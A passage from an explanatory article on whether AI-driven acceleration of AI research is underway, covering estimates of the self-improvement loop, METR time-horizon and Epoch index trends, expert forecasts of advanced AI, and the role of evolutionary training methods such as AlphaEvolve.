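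The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. Studies hadn't clearly shown by then that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported working four times as fast with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives the whole loop a strength of about 0.56.

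This estimate could be wrong in either direction. People tend to overstate how much AI helps them, and a survey of technical workers in 2026 found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would be about 4% per point. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. At that rate, the threshold falls to about 7%, which the 9% estimate exceeds. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the most recent points have probably added more than the early ones. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough but is getting stronger, and they don't rule out that progress will soon accelerate in a self-sustaining way.

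They also consider what could stop one. Better algorithms may help only in larger training runs, and AI researchers would still have to share a limited number of chips for their experiments. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. AI could also improve quickly only at tasks that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. AlphaEvolve's record so far fits that pattern.

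### Trends and forecasts

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need to do it. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a horizon of one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months later. METR later corrected the values for recent models, lowering them by up to 20%. In May 2026, it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is about the most its tasks can measure.

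The length of tasks that AI models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people, doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. For models since 2024, METR found a doubling time of about three months, while later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are closer to four. Getting from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about seven doublings. Models would get there in mid-2028 if each doubling took four months, and in spring 2030 if each took seven. But the tasks are mostly software tasks with clear goals that a computer can score, and a model that fails half the time isn't a substitute for an employee.

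Epoch's index has also risen quickly, from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch found that the growth rate nearly doubled in the spring of 2024. Since then it has been fairly steady, at about 15 points a year. A strong self-sustaining acceleration should eventually make each year's gain larger than the last, and the index doesn't clearly show that yet.

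Forecasters disagree by decades about when AI will overtake people. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent by about the end of 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, said later that year that 2030 was more likely. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help.

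The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, published much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its median expert expects artificial general intelligence in 2050 and its median superforecaster in 2047, if it arrives before 2100. Part of the gap comes from the definition, because the institute asked about AI that does better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, while Clark's forecast concerns one kind of work. The institute also says that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But faster search can't settle how far success on checkable tasks will carry over to everything else, and people who have seen the same trends still disagree about that.

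METR's and Epoch's measurements, and nearly all the reasons for the forecasts, don't depend on anyone training a competitive language model by evolution. Gradient descent trained GPT-4, GPT-5, the Claude models and the Gemini models inside AlphaEvolve. If Dust or a later method matched backpropagation with the same computation, developers would have a second way to train the same networks, but progress wouldn't necessarily speed up. It would speed up if the new method needed less computation or could train better networks that backpropagation can't handle. Evolutionary search will probably affect the pace of AI soonest through systems like AlphaEvolve, which improve the programs and chips that gradient descent runs on.
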